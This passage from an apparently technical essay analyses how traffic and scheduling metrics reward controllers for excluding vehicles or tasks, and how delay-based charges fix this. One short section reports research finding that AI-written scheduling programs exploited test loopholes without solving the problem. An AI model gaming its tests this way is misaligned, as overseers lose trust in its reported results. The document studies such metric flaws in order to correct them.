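| Images judged | Seconds for each | Chance each is right | Expected number right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 12% | 1.2 |
| 5 | 6 | 73% | 3.66 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 92% | 3.70 |
| 1 | 30 | Almost 100% | 1.0 |

The best policy drops six of the ten images. The total covers all ten and a dropped image adds nothing to it, so the policy is not gaming the metric. A manager who measured accuracy only over the judged images would prefer the last row, where the policy drops nine.

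A penalty for each dropped image would change the best policy. If the operator divides the time equally among the images kept, a penalty of 0.1 correct answers makes keeping five slightly better than keeping four. At 0.5, keeping all ten is best, although each then gets three seconds and nearly nine in ten judgements are wrong. Because the total time is fixed, a high penalty leads the operator to rush images instead of dropping them. If a glance is enough to avoid the penalty, the operator can also glance at six images and spend almost all the time on the other four.

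Srivastava and colleagues also consider an operator with no time limit, who loses 0.02 per second for every image still pending. The best policy is to drop the first four images, though without the penalty there would be no reason to drop any. While all ten are pending, the penalty is 0.2 per second, and even with the best length of time spent on the first image, it exceeds the value of the answer. Dropping that image immediately ends its share of the penalty. The policy then spends 6.8 seconds on the fifth image, rising to 8.9 on the last as fewer remain.

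A penalty for waiting can therefore encourage rejection if rejection carries no penalty. In this example, the operator has time to judge all ten images properly, for at least six seconds each, so a penalty of about 0.48 per dropped image would make doing so worthwhile.

### Late answers from language models

Services that run large language models face the same problem with requests that are already late. Operators often measure goodput, the rate at which a system completes requests within a target time. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Revisiting SLO and Goodput Metrics in LLM Serving* that a late request adds nothing to goodput even if the system finishes it. Abandoning it frees capacity for other requests and can raise goodput, but the user gets no complete answer.

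The proposed "smooth goodput" metric credits a request for each token (a piece of a word) it produces and deducts a penalty for the longest time the user had to wait with nothing to read, so a slightly late answer still has value. The formula still leaves some incentive to abandon requests. It computes the penalty from the tokens produced, so a system that stops early keeps the credit for those tokens and avoids the penalty for later ones. Stopping therefore scores higher if the rest of the answer would come very late.

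Wang and colleagues did not show a system that abandoned requests for this reason, but they did game a common metric in another way. Services often report the longest gaps between successive tokens. The researchers shortened those gaps by holding back finished tokens and releasing them at an even pace. Most tokens reached users later, and users spent no less time waiting for something to read.

The test itself can also hide an overload. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) warns against load generators that send a new request only after the previous one has finished. A slow system then receives less work, so its response times look healthy. The simulated merge, which admits fewer vehicles when it is congested, has a similar flaw.

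### Evidence from learned schedulers

The evidence for gaming is weaker here than in traffic. None of these studies trained one scheduler on a flawed metric and another on a sound one, then counted the tasks each left out, as Cui and colleagues did with vehicles.

Reward hacking occurs when language models write the scheduling software. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) describes AI systems that repeatedly rewrite and test algorithms for computer systems, including one that schedules jobs on cheap cloud machines that may become unavailable at any time. Some generated programs exploited loopholes in the tests without solving the problem. This was more common and harder to spot when the models could rewrite whole files instead of making limited edits. The paper does not report a program that raised its score by dropping jobs.

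Edge computing runs tasks on small servers near the user. Some recent work on learned controllers for edge computing uses metrics that would reveal rejected tasks. *Update for Decisions, Not Freshness* (2026) measures the share of all tasks completed before their deadlines, so a rejected task counts as a failure. It also measures the controller's decisions separately, taking into account that an overloaded server has to reject some tasks.

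Even when every failure counts, a controller can still strand one kind of task. Suppose each failed task carries the same penalty, and an urgent task needs as much server time as two ordinary ones. An overloaded controller then does better to fail the urgent task than the other two. *SLA-Aware Task Offloading in the IoT Edge-Cloud Continuum* (2026) compares such a flat penalty with ones that depend on the class of task. In one design, the penalty λ for a class changes after each of its tasks:

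λ ← max(0, λ + η(V − 0.05))

V is the share of the last 200 tasks in that class that missed their limits, and η sets how fast the penalty changes. If a quarter of the class's tasks keep missing their limits and η is 0.01, the penalty rises by 1 every 500 tasks until the scheduler no longer gains by neglecting that class. The penalty falls when fewer than 5% miss their limits.

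## Metrics that count every scheduled vehicle

Keeping vehicles out can improve a controller's score because it changes which vehicles the metric covers. One remedy is a metric that counts every vehicle scheduled to enter the road, whether or not it gets in. Cui and colleagues proposed judging controllers by outflow, and Veksler and colleagues later corrected the average-speed metric. Both changes penalize keeping vehicles out, but neither fully accounts for how long each driver waits.

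### Counting the vehicles that get out

Cui and colleagues define outflow as

outflow = (1/T) · Σₜ Oₜ

where Oₜ is the number of vehicles that leave during step t and T is the length of the episode. If the road starts empty, every vehicle due by the end has left, is still on the road, or is waiting outside, so

vehicles out = vehicles due − vehicles on the road at the end − vehicles outside at the end

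For human driving at the short merge, this is 611 − 46 − 132 = 433. A controller that blocks the entrance leaves more vehicles outside, and it can offset them only by leaving fewer on the road at the end, where human driving left only 46. Average speed has no such limit, so the controller trained on it could improve its score by leaving 220 vehicles outside.

Cui and colleagues write that delaying entry is "eventually penalized through reduced outflow". When this happens depends on the length of the simulation, because the equation uses only the situation at the end. Suppose a road can take one vehicle every two seconds, and one is due every three seconds for ten minutes. A controller closes the entrance for the first 200 seconds and then admits vehicles as fast as the road allows. Ignoring the time needed to cross the road, the road's outflow is zero if the simulation stops at 200 seconds,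 25% below normal at 400 seconds, and normal at 600. By then all 200 vehicles have got through, after waiting 100 seconds on average. At the short merge, demand exceeded what any controller let in, so there was no spare capacity to catch up later.

On a long road, the episode can end before the penalty takes effect. At the speed of human traffic, vehicles that enter the I-696 model in the second half of an episode cannot leave before it ends. A controller could therefore close the entrance halfway through without losing any outflow.

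Outflow also gives every vehicle the same weight, wherever it comes from and however long it has waited. At the short merge, only about 56 of the 611 vehicles were due on the ramp. If they all waited and the highway could then admit all of its own traffic, about 530 vehicles would get out, more than the 501 achieved by the controller trained on outflow. The automated cars were all on the highway, so they could not block the ramp by parking on it, but a steady stream of fast highway traffic might have kept ramp vehicles waiting, because the slower of two vehicles gave way when they reached the simulated junction together. Cui and colleagues report totals for the two roads combined, so their results don't show how long the ramp drivers waited. They mention minimising the longest delay of any vehicle as an alternative objective that would prevent starvation, but chose to study efficiency.

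### Starting the clock at the scheduled entry

Veksler and colleagues keep speed as the measure but start each vehicle's clock when it is due. The boundary-aware speed of vehicle i is

v̄ᵢ = Lᵢ / (min(T_f, T_sim) − T_s)

where Lᵢ is the distance it drives on the simulated road, T_s its scheduled entry time, T_f the time it leaves, and T_sim the time when the simulation ends.

A car that enters on time and crosses 700 metres at 19.3 metres per second takes about 36 seconds, so its boundary-aware speed is also 19.3 metres per second. If it first waits 60 seconds to enter, its boundary-aware speed falls to 700/96.3, or about 7.3 metres per second. Human-driven traffic at the short merge averages the same speed, so a one-minute wait cancels the benefit of the clear road.

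The cap at T_sim allows vehicles that have not finished to be scored. A car still driving at that point scores the distance it has covered divided by the time since it was due. A car that never enters has covered no distance, so it scores zero whether it was due fifteen minutes or five seconds before the end. The metric therefore does not distinguish a long exclusion from a trivial one.

Veksler and colleagues then compare each vehicle with itself in a simulation of human traffic:

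J = (1/N) · Σᵢ (v̄ᵢ with the controller − v̄ᵢ in human traffic) / v̄ᵢ in human traffic

N is the number of vehicles using the road during the evaluation period. A vehicle contributes +20% if the controller raises its speed from 10 to 12 metres per second, and −100% if the controller shuts it out. The comparison allows for some vehicles being due at worse moments than others. But the formula is undefined for a vehicle that never gets in under human driving, because it divides by zero. Veksler and colleagues' highway may have had no such vehicles, but the short merge had 132.

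Counting a waiting vehicle as stationary is an approximation, as an earlier version of the paper acknowledges. On a real road, the car in the example would spend its 60 seconds in a queue further back. If the queue crept along at 3 metres per second, the car would cover another 180 metres, which would raise its average speed from 7.3 to about 9.1 metres per second. The metric therefore penalises entry delay somewhat too heavily, by an amount that depends on where the simulated road begins.

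### Keeping the schedule out of the controller's reach

The correction works only if N and every T_s are fixed before the simulation starts. If T_s were the time a vehicle entered, the metric would again leave out the vehicle's wait to enter. If the simulator created each vehicle only after the previous one had entered, a slow controller would face less demand and no queue would form. The comparison with human traffic also requires both simulations to use the same list of vehicles and times, since otherwise the two speeds for vehicle i would belong to different trips.

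On a fixed route, a higher average speed means the trip takes less time, but a controller that can also choose routes can raise a car's average speed by sending it on a slower detour. A car that drives two kilometres in 150 seconds averages 13.3 metres per second, while one that takes the direct one-kilometre road in 100 seconds averages only 10. Dividing the length of the shortest route by the total time would remove this incentive for cars that arrive.

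Simulation software can also drop vehicles from the count without the designer noticing. By default, according to SUMO's *TripInfo* manual page, the simulator writes a trip record only when a vehicle arrives. The recorded duration starts at the actual entry, and the entry delay is in a separate field. For a vehicle that has arrived, the boundary-aware speed is

route length / (duration + entry delay)

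The designer must turn on one SUMO option to record vehicles still on the road at the end and another to record those that never entered. A reply on SUMO's mailing list, *Regarding vehicle delay in the virtual queues*, recommends the second option to a user who wanted the total delay from origin to destination, and notes that SUMO's lost-time figure excludes the wait to enter. Vehicles that SUMO discards for waiting too long must stay in N with a score of zero, or a controller could improve its average by making them wait until SUMO deletes them.

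Traffic engineers knew about this gap long before learned controllers exploited it. The Federal Highway Administration's *Traffic Analysis Toolbox Volume VI* (2007) notes that some simulation tools include the delay of vehicles denied entry in total vehicle-hours, but most do not, so the analyst must add it. The Texas Department of Transportation's manual warns in *13.6 Unmet Demand* that models do not track vehicles denied entry. It advises analysts to lengthen the modelled road until it holds the longest queue, and to run the simulation from before congestion begins until after it clears. If some vehicles still cannot enter, analysts should adjust the results and typically report the delay of this unmet demand separately.

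An engineer comparing a few hand-made designs can make such corrections afterwards, but a learning algorithm trains on whatever number the software returns over thousands of simulations. The correction must therefore be made before training starts.

### The highway experiments

Veksler and colleagues tested their controllers on the four-lane stretch of Interstate 24. Each simulation lasted 500 seconds and involved about 1,000 vehicles, with the highway at its maximum inflow of 1,800 vehicles per hour in each lane. After a minute, vehicles merged from the ramp for 50 seconds at 7, 14 or 30 per minute. The researchers set the share of vehicles whose adaptive cruise control accepted commands to 20%, 60% or 100%.

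Every 2.5 seconds, the learned controller chose how much space these vehicles should keep in front of them on two 100-metre segments just before the junction. Larger gaps thin out the traffic where ramp vehicles need to join. One version of the controller set the gap in seconds and the other in metres. The comparison included human traffic, a learned controller that set speed limits, and a conventional variable speed limit that applied whenever a vehicle was on the ramp. To make the conventional limit a strong competitor, the researchers tried values in steps of 10% of the normal limit and kept the best.

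Both versions of the headway controller outperformed these alternatives. Across the test conditions, average speed was up to 10.6% higher than in human traffic and up to 6.7% higher than with the conventional variable limit. The gains were largest where more vehicles accepted commands. The earlier version of the paper, which tested only gaps set in seconds, reported a gain of up to 7% over human traffic on the four-lane road.

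The metric includes entry delay, so the controllers cannot have achieved these gains just by making vehicles wait uncounted outside the road. Veksler and colleagues argue for the metric from its formula but don't test it experimentally. They do not also score the same controllers by ordinary average speed to see whether the ranking changes, so it is unknown whether average speed would have been misleading on this highway.

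### Rescoring the controllers at the merge

The published results for the short merge allow a rough test. Suppose the queue outside grows steadily from zero, vehicles enter in the order they were due, and each then drives the full 700 metres at the published average speed. If a controller admits E of the 611 vehicles, a vehicle due s seconds into the episode waits s · (611/E − 1) seconds. A vehicle due after five minutes waits about 169 seconds with the speed-trained controller and 83 seconds under human driving. Scoring all 611 vehicles this way gives the estimates in the last two columns.

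| Reward used in training | Published average speed (m/s) | Mean boundary-aware speed (m/s) | Mean time since scheduled entry (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (human driving) | 7.27 | 3.0 | 183 |
| Original Flow reward | 18.95 | 5.3 | 128 |
| Average speed | 19.34 | 3.0 | 203 |
| Outflow | 16.21 | 5.9 | 113 |

Under the new metric, the outflow-trained controller replaces the speed-trained one in first place. The speed-trained controller still scores about the same as human driving, even though its mean time is 20 seconds longer and 11% fewer vehicles get out. Vehicles due in the first three and a half minutes benefit from the speed-trained controller because the road is clear and they have not yet had to wait long. Vehicles due later do worse, but the very high speeds of the early vehicles offset their low or zero speeds.

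Comparing each vehicle's speed with its own speed in human traffic works better here. Over the 479 vehicles that enter under human driving, the speed-trained controller scores about 17% below human traffic. The vehicles it delays most were already slow in human traffic, so a given loss of speed is a larger percentage for them. The comparison has to leave out the other 132 vehicles because they have no baseline speed.

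### Fast trips can hide slow ones

The near-tie at the merge follows from a general property of average speed, which an invented example with two cars illustrates. No experiment has shown a controller exploiting this property under boundary-aware speed. In the example, each car has to travel one kilometre, and the times include any wait to enter.

| Travel times of the two cars (s) | Mean of the two speeds (m/s) | Total distance / total time (m/s) | Mean travel time (s) | Longest travel time (s) | Cars out after six minutes |
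|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 100 | 100 | 2 |
| 60 and 140 | 11.9 | 10.0 | 100 | 140 | 2 |
| 60 and 300 | 10.0 | 5.6 | 180 | 300 | 2 |

In the second row, one driver's trip is 40 seconds shorter and the other's is 40 seconds longer. Total travel time is unchanged, but mean speed is 19% higher. In the third row, the slower driver takes five minutes and the two trips together take 80% longer than when both drivers took 100 seconds, yet mean speed is the same.

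Speed is distance divided by time, so cutting one second from a trip of distance L and duration T seconds raises the speed by roughly L/T². Saving a second on the 60-second trip raises speed more than five times as much as saving one on the 140-second trip. A controller that can shift delay between cars therefore scores better by delaying the car that is already slower.

Comparing each car with itself does not help in this example. If both cars took 100 seconds in human traffic and now take 60 and 140 seconds, their speeds change by +67% and −29%, an average gain of 19%. The comparison helped at the merge because the vehicles that lost most had low baseline speeds, but here the two baselines are equal.

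A controller could also still strand vehicles, because no vehicle can score below zero. In Veksler and colleagues' heaviest scenario, about 25 vehicles merge into a stream of roughly 1,000. If all 25 were stuck on the ramp and their scores fell by 100%, a gain of little more than 2.5% for each highway vehicle would offset the loss. Their headway controllers were unlikely to do this, because they could only lengthen gaps beyond the usual 1.5 seconds or 2.5 metres, and longer gaps make merging easier. A controller that could stop cars on the ramp would not be limited in this way.

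### Mean time, longest delay and combinations

Dividing the total distance by the total time, instead of averaging the vehicles' separate speeds, is the smallest change that removes the reward for unequal delay. This gives 10 metres per second in both of the first two rows. If every vehicle completes a fixed route, this metric ranks controllers in the same order as mean travel time, so a second of delay counts equally for every driver.

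To calculate mean travel time, however, researchers have to time each vehicle from its scheduled entry, and they often start later. *A Semi Centralized Training Decentralized Execution Architecture* (2025), a study of traffic signals, averages over all vehicles in the simulation but times each one from when it actually enters the network. *Topology-Assisted Spatio-Temporal Pattern Disentangling for Scalable MARL in Large-scale Autonomous Traffic Control* (2025) averages only over vehicles that complete their trips.

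The traveler travel time used for the Ingolstadt signals includes entry delay and unfinished trips, but Nguyen and colleagues note that it still tends to favour controllers that leave more demand unserved, because measurement stops at the end of the hour. Running the simulation until every scheduled vehicle has arrived would remove this bias. But if a controller permanently stranded a vehicle, the simulation would never end, so it needs a time limit and a large penalty for each vehicle still waiting at that point.

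Even a complete mean doesn't show how delay is distributed among drivers. It is 100 seconds in each of the first two rows, and it can improve when one driver is stranded if enough others gain. Minimising the longest delay protects that driver but doesn't reward reducing anyone else's delay. If a breakdown holds one car for ten minutes whatever the controller does, the other cars could each wait nine minutes without affecting the score. A percentile is less sensitive to a single breakdown, but a controller judged by the time within which 95% of vehicles finish can leave the other 5% stranded, or 50 vehicles in 1,000, without worsening its score.

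Squaring each travel time before averaging is a compromise between the mean and the maximum. Two trips of 100 seconds have an average square of 10,000, while trips of 60 and 140 seconds, which have the same mean, have an average square of 11,600. Every added second raises the average square, but a second added to a long trip raises it more than a second added to a short one. Squaring is only one option, and the designer has to decide how strongly to favour equal travel times.

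Reporting several metrics makes any one weakness harder to miss. The Federal Highway Administration's guide recommends five measures for decision-makers: throughput, mean delay, a travel time index (actual travel time relative to travel time on a clear road), the freeway segments where traffic has broken down, and the street junctions with long queues, overflowing turning lanes or blocked exits. The last two identify places, so they can reveal a neglected ramp whose drivers barely affect the average. TxDOT's *13.2 Project Scope* includes both average speed and latent demand (traffic that could not enter) among its network-wide measures. A controller that raised average speed by keeping vehicles out would also raise latent demand.

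A study can report several metrics and still miss vehicles waiting to enter the network. *An LLM-Powered Cooperative Framework for Large-Scale Multi-Vehicle Navigation* (2025) reports travel time, waiting time, delay and throughput. Its travel times cover only completed trips, and its waiting time covers vehicles in the network. If a vehicle that was due to finish its trip never enters the network, throughput is the only one of the four that must fall, and throughput alone doesn't show how long or where the vehicle waited.

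Nguyen and colleagues account for every vehicle. Each of the 4,240 vehicles scheduled in Ingolstadt either finishes within the hour, finishes in the 43 seconds the simulation runs afterwards, is still on the road at the end, or never enters. The four counts must add up to 4,240, so no vehicle can disappear from the results. Counting trips also revealed differences that the average time did not. In nine runs with simplified versions of the controller's prediction model, one version completed 46 fewer trips and another 34 fewer, but neither clearly changed traveler travel time.

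A designer who reports several metrics still has to decide which controller is best. If the designer reports five numbers but chooses by average speed, the other four do not affect the choice. The designer could instead set limits first, rejecting any controller that leaves more vehicles outside than human driving does or that makes drivers from any one entrance wait much longer, and then choose the one with the lowest mean time from the rest. At the short merge, the first limit would rule out the speed-trained controller. Checking the second would require separate figures for the highway and the ramp.

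## Rewards that charge for delay

A metric that counts every scheduled vehicle usually gives a score only after vehicles have finished their trips, but a learning algorithm needs feedback sooner. A delay penalty provides feedback at every step. In the simplest version, the controller loses one point per second for each vehicle that was due to start and has not yet finished its trip, including vehicles still waiting to enter the road.

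### Adding up the charge

Suppose vehicle i is due at time aᵢ and finishes at time eᵢ, and n(t) is the number of vehicles at second t that were due and have not finished. If every vehicle finishes, the total charge is

Σₜ n(t) = Σᵢ (eᵢ − aᵢ)

Both sides equal the vehicles' total time from scheduled arrival to completion. The left side adds up the number of vehicles at each second, and the right side adds up the time each vehicle takes.

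In an invented example, vehicles A, B and C are due at 0, 10 and 20 seconds. The controller can admit all three on schedule, hold C outside until 60 seconds, or never admit C. The simulation ends at 120 seconds.

| What the controller does | Time since due for A, B and C (s) | Charge for everyone due | Charge only for vehicles on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admits all three on schedule | 40, 50, 60 | 150 | 150 |
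| Holds C outside until 60 s | 35, 45, 75 | 155 | 115 |
| Never admits C | 35, 45, 100 | 180 | 80 |

When all three vehicles enter on schedule, one is unfinished for the first 10 seconds, two for the next 10, three for the next 20, two for the next 20 and one for the last 20. The charge is 10 + 20 + 60 + 40 + 20 = 150, which equals the sum of the three trip times, 40 + 50 + 60.

Holding C outside saves A and B five seconds each but delays C by fifteen, so the full charge rises. A second in the queue outside adds as much to the charge as a second on the road, so the controller gains nothing by moving the wait from the road to the queue. If the charge covers only vehicles on the road, keeping C out looks like a large improvement, and an empty road gets the best possible score, zero.

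The identity is a form of Little's law, a result in queueing theory named after John Little, who proved it in 1961:

L = λW

Little's law is L = λW, where L is the average number of items in a system, λ is the average number arriving per unit of time, and W is the average time each one spends there. Little (2011), in *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary*, gives a short proof for a system that is empty at the start and end of a period of length T. If N items arrive and A is the area under the graph of n(t), the number of items in the system at time t, then L = A/T, λ = N/T and W = A/N, so L = λW. A appears in both L and W because each item in the system adds to the count and accumulates waiting time at once. In the first row of the table, A is 150 and N is 3, so W is 50 seconds.

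The proof doesn't require steady traffic, so it covers a rush hour. When the schedule fixes N, a lower total charge always means a lower mean time. Mao and colleagues relied on the same arithmetic when they gave DeepRM a charge of 1 per step for every unfinished job.

The charge also corrects a weakness of outflow, which gives every exit the same weight no matter when it happens. In a simulation that lasts K seconds, a vehicle that leaves at time e avoids K − e points. *Review of Road Traffic Control Strategies* (Papageorgiou, Diakaki and colleagues, 2003) shows that, for any road network whose demand doesn't depend on the controls, minimising the charge is therefore the same as maximising the number of exits weighted by the time remaining. A controller that closes an entrance for 200 seconds and catches up by the end can have normal outflow, but if 200 vehicles waited 100 seconds on average,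 those waits add 20,000 points to its charge.

### A reward for the highway controllers

Veksler and colleagues trained their headway controllers on a version of this charge. At each step the reward is

r = (1/C) · Σᵢ [(vᵢ − v_free) / v_free] · Δt

where vᵢ is a vehicle's speed, v_free the speed limit where it is, Δt the half-second step and C a constant. The sum includes vehicles that congestion has kept from entering, at zero speed. A stationary vehicle contributes −1 per second before scaling by C, and one driving at the limit contributes nothing.

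Under a constant speed limit, one vehicle's terms add up to

Σₜ [(vᵢ − v_free) / v_free] · Δt = (distance driven / v_free) − time since scheduled entry = −delay

The speed limit on the two-kilometre road is 31.29 metres per second, so a clear trip takes 64 seconds. Suppose a car waits 20 seconds to enter and then drives at 25 metres per second for 80 seconds. The wait adds −20 to the reward, and the drive adds about −0.2 per second, or −16 in total. The sum is −36, which matches the 36 seconds the car lost compared with a clear trip. The result also holds if the limit varies along the route, because each metre driven earns credit for the time it would take at the local limit.

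Flow's `min_delay` function uses the same fraction, but it counts only vehicles on the road and divides the total by their number, so it again rewards average speed. Dividing by a constant avoids this, because the controller can't change the constant by keeping vehicles out.

Veksler and colleagues judged the finished controllers by boundary-aware speed but did not train on it, because a vehicle's average speed is known only when its trip ends. A trip takes at least 64 seconds, or about 25 of the controller's decisions, whereas the delay reward responds as soon as traffic slows. They describe the total delay reward as a weighted version of the final metric, so maximising one approximately maximises the other.

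Mean speed can rise when a controller shortens one trip and lengthens another by the same amount, but the delay reward does not change, because total time is the same. In this respect the training reward is sounder than the metric it stands in for, since a controller can't increase it by making a slow trip slower to speed up a fast one by the same amount.

The gains over human traffic show that a controller can learn from this reward. Veksler and colleagues did not train another controller on a version of the reward that omits the waiting vehicles, so only the arithmetic supports the claim that counting them prevents exclusion.

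### Cars that gained by staying on the road

Cui and colleagues tested a simpler time penalty at the short merge. Each automated car ran the same policy using its own sensors, without communication. The outflow reward was unsuitable because each car received rewards only while it was on the road, and a car's driving affects outflow mainly after it has left.

At each step on the road, a car received

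−η₁ + η₂ · (average speed of all vehicles on the road / maximum speed)

The first term is the car's own time penalty, the second is a speed reward that all the cars share, and the weights η₁ and η₂ add up to 1. Some versions also gave a bonus of 20 when the car left.

| Time penalty η₁ | Shared speed η₂ | Exit bonus | Outflow (vehicles per hour) | Inflow (vehicles per hour) | Average speed (m/s) |
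|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human driving | – | – | 1,558 | 1,725 | 7.27 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 271 | 567 | 1.54 |
| 0 | 1 | 20 | 1,745 | 1,808 | 13.11 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1,750 | 1,808 | 16.01 |
| 1 | 0 | 20 | 1,772 | 1,832 | 15.91 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 1,622 | 1,685 | 13.99 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 20 | 1,797 | 1,857 | 16.03 |

With the shared speed reward alone, outflow fell to about 17% of the human level. A car earned reward for every time step it spent on the road and none after it left. Early in training, traffic was slow no matter what one car did, so a car that stayed twice as long collected about twice as much reward. Cui and colleagues saw the resulting policy stop an automated car while merging vehicles passed at full speed.

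The published rates fit that description. Over 1,000 seconds, about 157 vehicles entered and 75 left, so about 82 were still on the road at the end. At 7.5 metres per stopped vehicle, they would take up about 615 metres, roughly the length of the highway before the junction. Outflow was not far above the 200 vehicles per hour expected on the ramp.

The central controller trained on the same speed measure had reached 19.34 metres per second, because its reward continued after any one car left. The self-controlled cars did not achieve a high average speed. Cui and colleagues call the result a local optimum, and a rough calculation supports them. If the maximum speed is 30 metres per second and the discount factor is 0.99 per step, a car that crosses at 16 metres per second in 88 steps earns about 31 points (47 without discounting). One that stays for 1,900 steps at the reported average of 1.54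 earns about 5 (98 without discounting). Lingering may therefore have been a habit that training failed to remove, rather than the best way to earn the reward.

A large enough time penalty removes the incentive to delay. If s is a car's average speed as a share of the maximum, staying one more step adds −η₁ + η₂s to its reward, which is positive only when s exceeds η₁/η₂. Since s cannot exceed 1, a car never gains from an extra step if η₁ is at least as large as η₂. Every mixture Cui and colleagues tested met this condition except the two with no time penalty.

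An exit bonus works less directly, because a car can stay and collect it later. Postponing a bonus of 20 by one step reduces its value by 20(1 − γ), or 0.2 points with a discount factor γ of 0.99. A car therefore gains by staying whenever the speed reward is above 0.2 per step. Even so, the bonus raised outflow from 271 to 1,745 in the experiment.

The smaller differences in the table are less certain. Cui and colleagues chose the best of three training runs for each reward and report that performance varied a lot during training. Lingering does not easily explain the 1,622 for the mixture without a bonus, since the car still lost at least 0.8 points for each step on the road. The best mixture, at 1,797, did about as well as the central controller trained on outflow.

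This penalty also covers much less than one that counts every vehicle due to travel. It applies only to automated cars, which make up a tenth of the highway traffic, and only after they enter. A car that loses 30 seconds just inside the entrance is penalized the same as one that loses them at the junction, even though it also keeps the vehicles behind it off the road. The penalty therefore removes the incentive to linger, but some incentive to keep vehicles out may remain. This experiment showed little sign of such exclusion. Inflow was above the human level for every mixture with a time penalty except the one with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and no bonus, where it was about 2% below.

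### When holding vehicles back helps

Traffic engineers hold vehicles back on purpose, so forbidding it in the reward would rule out some good control. The Federal Highway Administration describes ramp meters as traffic signals on freeway on-ramps. They release vehicles one at a time, which limits the traffic entering the freeway and breaks up the groups that make merging difficult. Perimeter control similarly limits the traffic entering a congested city district. Hu and Ma (2023) study the two methods together in *Demonstration-guided Deep Reinforcement Learning for Coordinated Ramp Metering and Perimeter Control*.

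Ramp metering can help because a bottleneck often passes fewer vehicles once a queue has formed. Papageorgiou and colleagues put this capacity drop at 5% to 10%. Cassidy and Rudjanakanoknad (2005), in *On-Ramp Metering Experiments to Increase Freeway Merge Capacity*, used video to study the drop at a merge in San Diego. A queue formed in the lane next to the ramp. When about 16 vehicles had accumulated there, drivers began changing lanes to get around them, which spread the slowdown across the freeway. On one morning, outflow fell from 9,600 to 8,700 vehicles per hour.

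The researchers then reduced the ramp's metering rate from 740 to 400 vehicles per hour for brief periods. Lane changing fell at once, and the freeway queue at the merge cleared after twelve minutes. When they restored the higher rate four minutes later, outflow returned to 9,600 and stayed there for four minutes before the drop recurred.

Subtracting one point per second for each waiting vehicle, whether on the freeway or the ramp, rewards this recovery. The number waiting equals the number that have arrived minus the number that have left. Raising outflow by 900 vehicles per hour for four minutes lets out 60 more vehicles. If outflow was otherwise unchanged, the two queues together were 60 vehicles shorter afterwards, which saves 60 points per second for as long as the difference lasts.

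Papageorgiou and colleagues give a calculation for a freeway where demand exceeds capacity by 20% and congestion cuts capacity by 5%. With an illustrative capacity of 6,000 vehicles per hour, 7,200 arrive each hour. Without metering, 5,700 get through and the queue grows by 1,500 per hour. With metering, 6,000 get through and the queue grows by 1,200. After an hour, drivers have waited a total of 600 vehicle-hours instead of 750, which is 20% less, even though the queue on the ramp is longer.

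Holding vehicles back lowers the charge only if it saves more waiting than it causes. Suppose a meter delays 30 ramp vehicles by a minute each, adding 1,800 vehicle-seconds of waiting. The total falls by 600 if this saves 400 freeway vehicles six seconds each, but rises by 200 if it saves them only four seconds each. Zhang and Levinson (2010), in *Ramp metering and freeway bottleneck capacity*, state the same condition using curves for cumulative arrivals and cumulative departures. The area between the curves is the total charge, so with fixed demand, metering reduces delay only if it shrinks that area.

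The speed-trained controller at the short merge would fail this test. By the earlier estimate, its vehicles took 203 seconds from their scheduled entry, compared with 183 under human driving. Over 611 vehicles, that adds about 12,000 vehicle-seconds.

Metering can also help without raising the bottleneck's capacity. A long freeway queue blocks exits upstream and traps drivers who would have left before the bottleneck. On city streets, a full road stops vehicles from crossing the junction behind it even on green, and the blockage can spread until traffic locks up. In a simulation of Amsterdam's ring road that Papageorgiou and colleagues report, uncontrolled congestion blocked almost half of the exits during the morning peak. Optimal metering reduced total time, including waits on the ramps, by 43.5%.

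Hu and Ma trained controllers by reinforcement learning to minimise travellers' total travel time. In a simulated Hong Kong network, combining ramp metering with perimeter control worked 8.7% better than ramp metering alone and 22.6% better than perimeter control alone. A controller can therefore learn to restrict entry where that is useful from a reward based on everyone's travel time.

### The ramp-meter shutdown of 2000

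Minnesota ran a rare large-scale test of ramp meters, which hold traffic back at freeway entrances. Some residents of Minneapolis and Saint Paul doubted that the meters helped, and the state legislature ordered a shutdown study. Engineers turned off about 430 meters for nearly eight weeks in autumn 2000. Cambridge Systematics' *Twin Cities Ramp Meter Evaluation* (2001) compares traffic on four freeway corridors before and during the shutdown.

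Without the meters, the average wait of 2.3 minutes at the ramps almost disappeared, but the roughly nine-mile test stretches took 2.5 minutes (22%) longer to drive. Freeway traffic volume fell by 9%, and seasonally adjusted crashes rose by 26%.

The effect on total time varied by road, direction and time of day. On Interstate 494 northbound in the afternoon, the shutdown added 1.3 minutes on the freeway and saved 3.7 on the ramps. Multiplying by the traffic volumes Cambridge Systematics reports gives roughly 260 vehicle-hours lost on the freeway per peak period and 420 saved on the ramps. Southbound in the morning, about 900 were lost on the freeway and 360 saved on the ramps. Similar estimates for all eight combinations suggest that metering reduced total time in four and increased it in the other four. A delay charge would have favoured shorter waits at the meters in those other four.

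Cambridge Systematics estimated that metering saved only 25,121 hours of ordinary travel time a year across the region, but prevented 2.6 million hours of unexpected delay. The second figure reflects day-to-day variation in travel times, which a penalty on total travel time does not measure. Metering was barely justified by savings in ordinary travel time alone, and most of its value came from making journeys more predictable and safer.

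The shutdown also provided evidence on the capacity drop. Zhang and Levinson compared 27 bottlenecks over seven weeks with meters and seven without. According to *Ramp Metering and the Capacity of Active Freeway Bottlenecks*, an account of the same study, metering made the period of high flow before queues formed 73% longer, and raised flow by 2% during that period and by 3% after queues formed. These increases in flow are much smaller than the recovery in San Diego, so a controller has less to gain from holding drivers back.

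### Delay that the charge can miss

The identity fails if some vehicles haven't finished when the simulation ends. Little's original proof allowed for such carry-over at the start and end of a period, and *Statistical Analysis with Little's Law* describes how to estimate and remove the resulting bias in measured data. A controller can exploit this during training. If it blocks a ramp one minute before the simulation ends, the penalty is at most 60 points for each vehicle then waiting, even if the queue would take ten minutes to clear.

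A short episode can also make good metering look bad. In San Diego, the researchers restricted the ramp at 6:21, but the higher outflow did not return until 6:37. A ten-minute episode would have recorded the longer ramp queue and none of the benefit. Veksler and colleagues chose episodes long enough for congestion to form and clear, with six and a half minutes remaining after the last vehicles were due on the ramp. Where congestion lasts longer, designers can extend the simulation or add a final penalty for the time each remaining vehicle still needs.

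Discounting makes later delay cheaper even in a long episode. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a decision every 2.5 seconds, a second of delay five minutes away counts for only 0.30 of an immediate one. The controller would then prefer 300 vehicle-seconds of delay in five minutes' time to 100 now. The discounted charge for one vehicle also has a ceiling:

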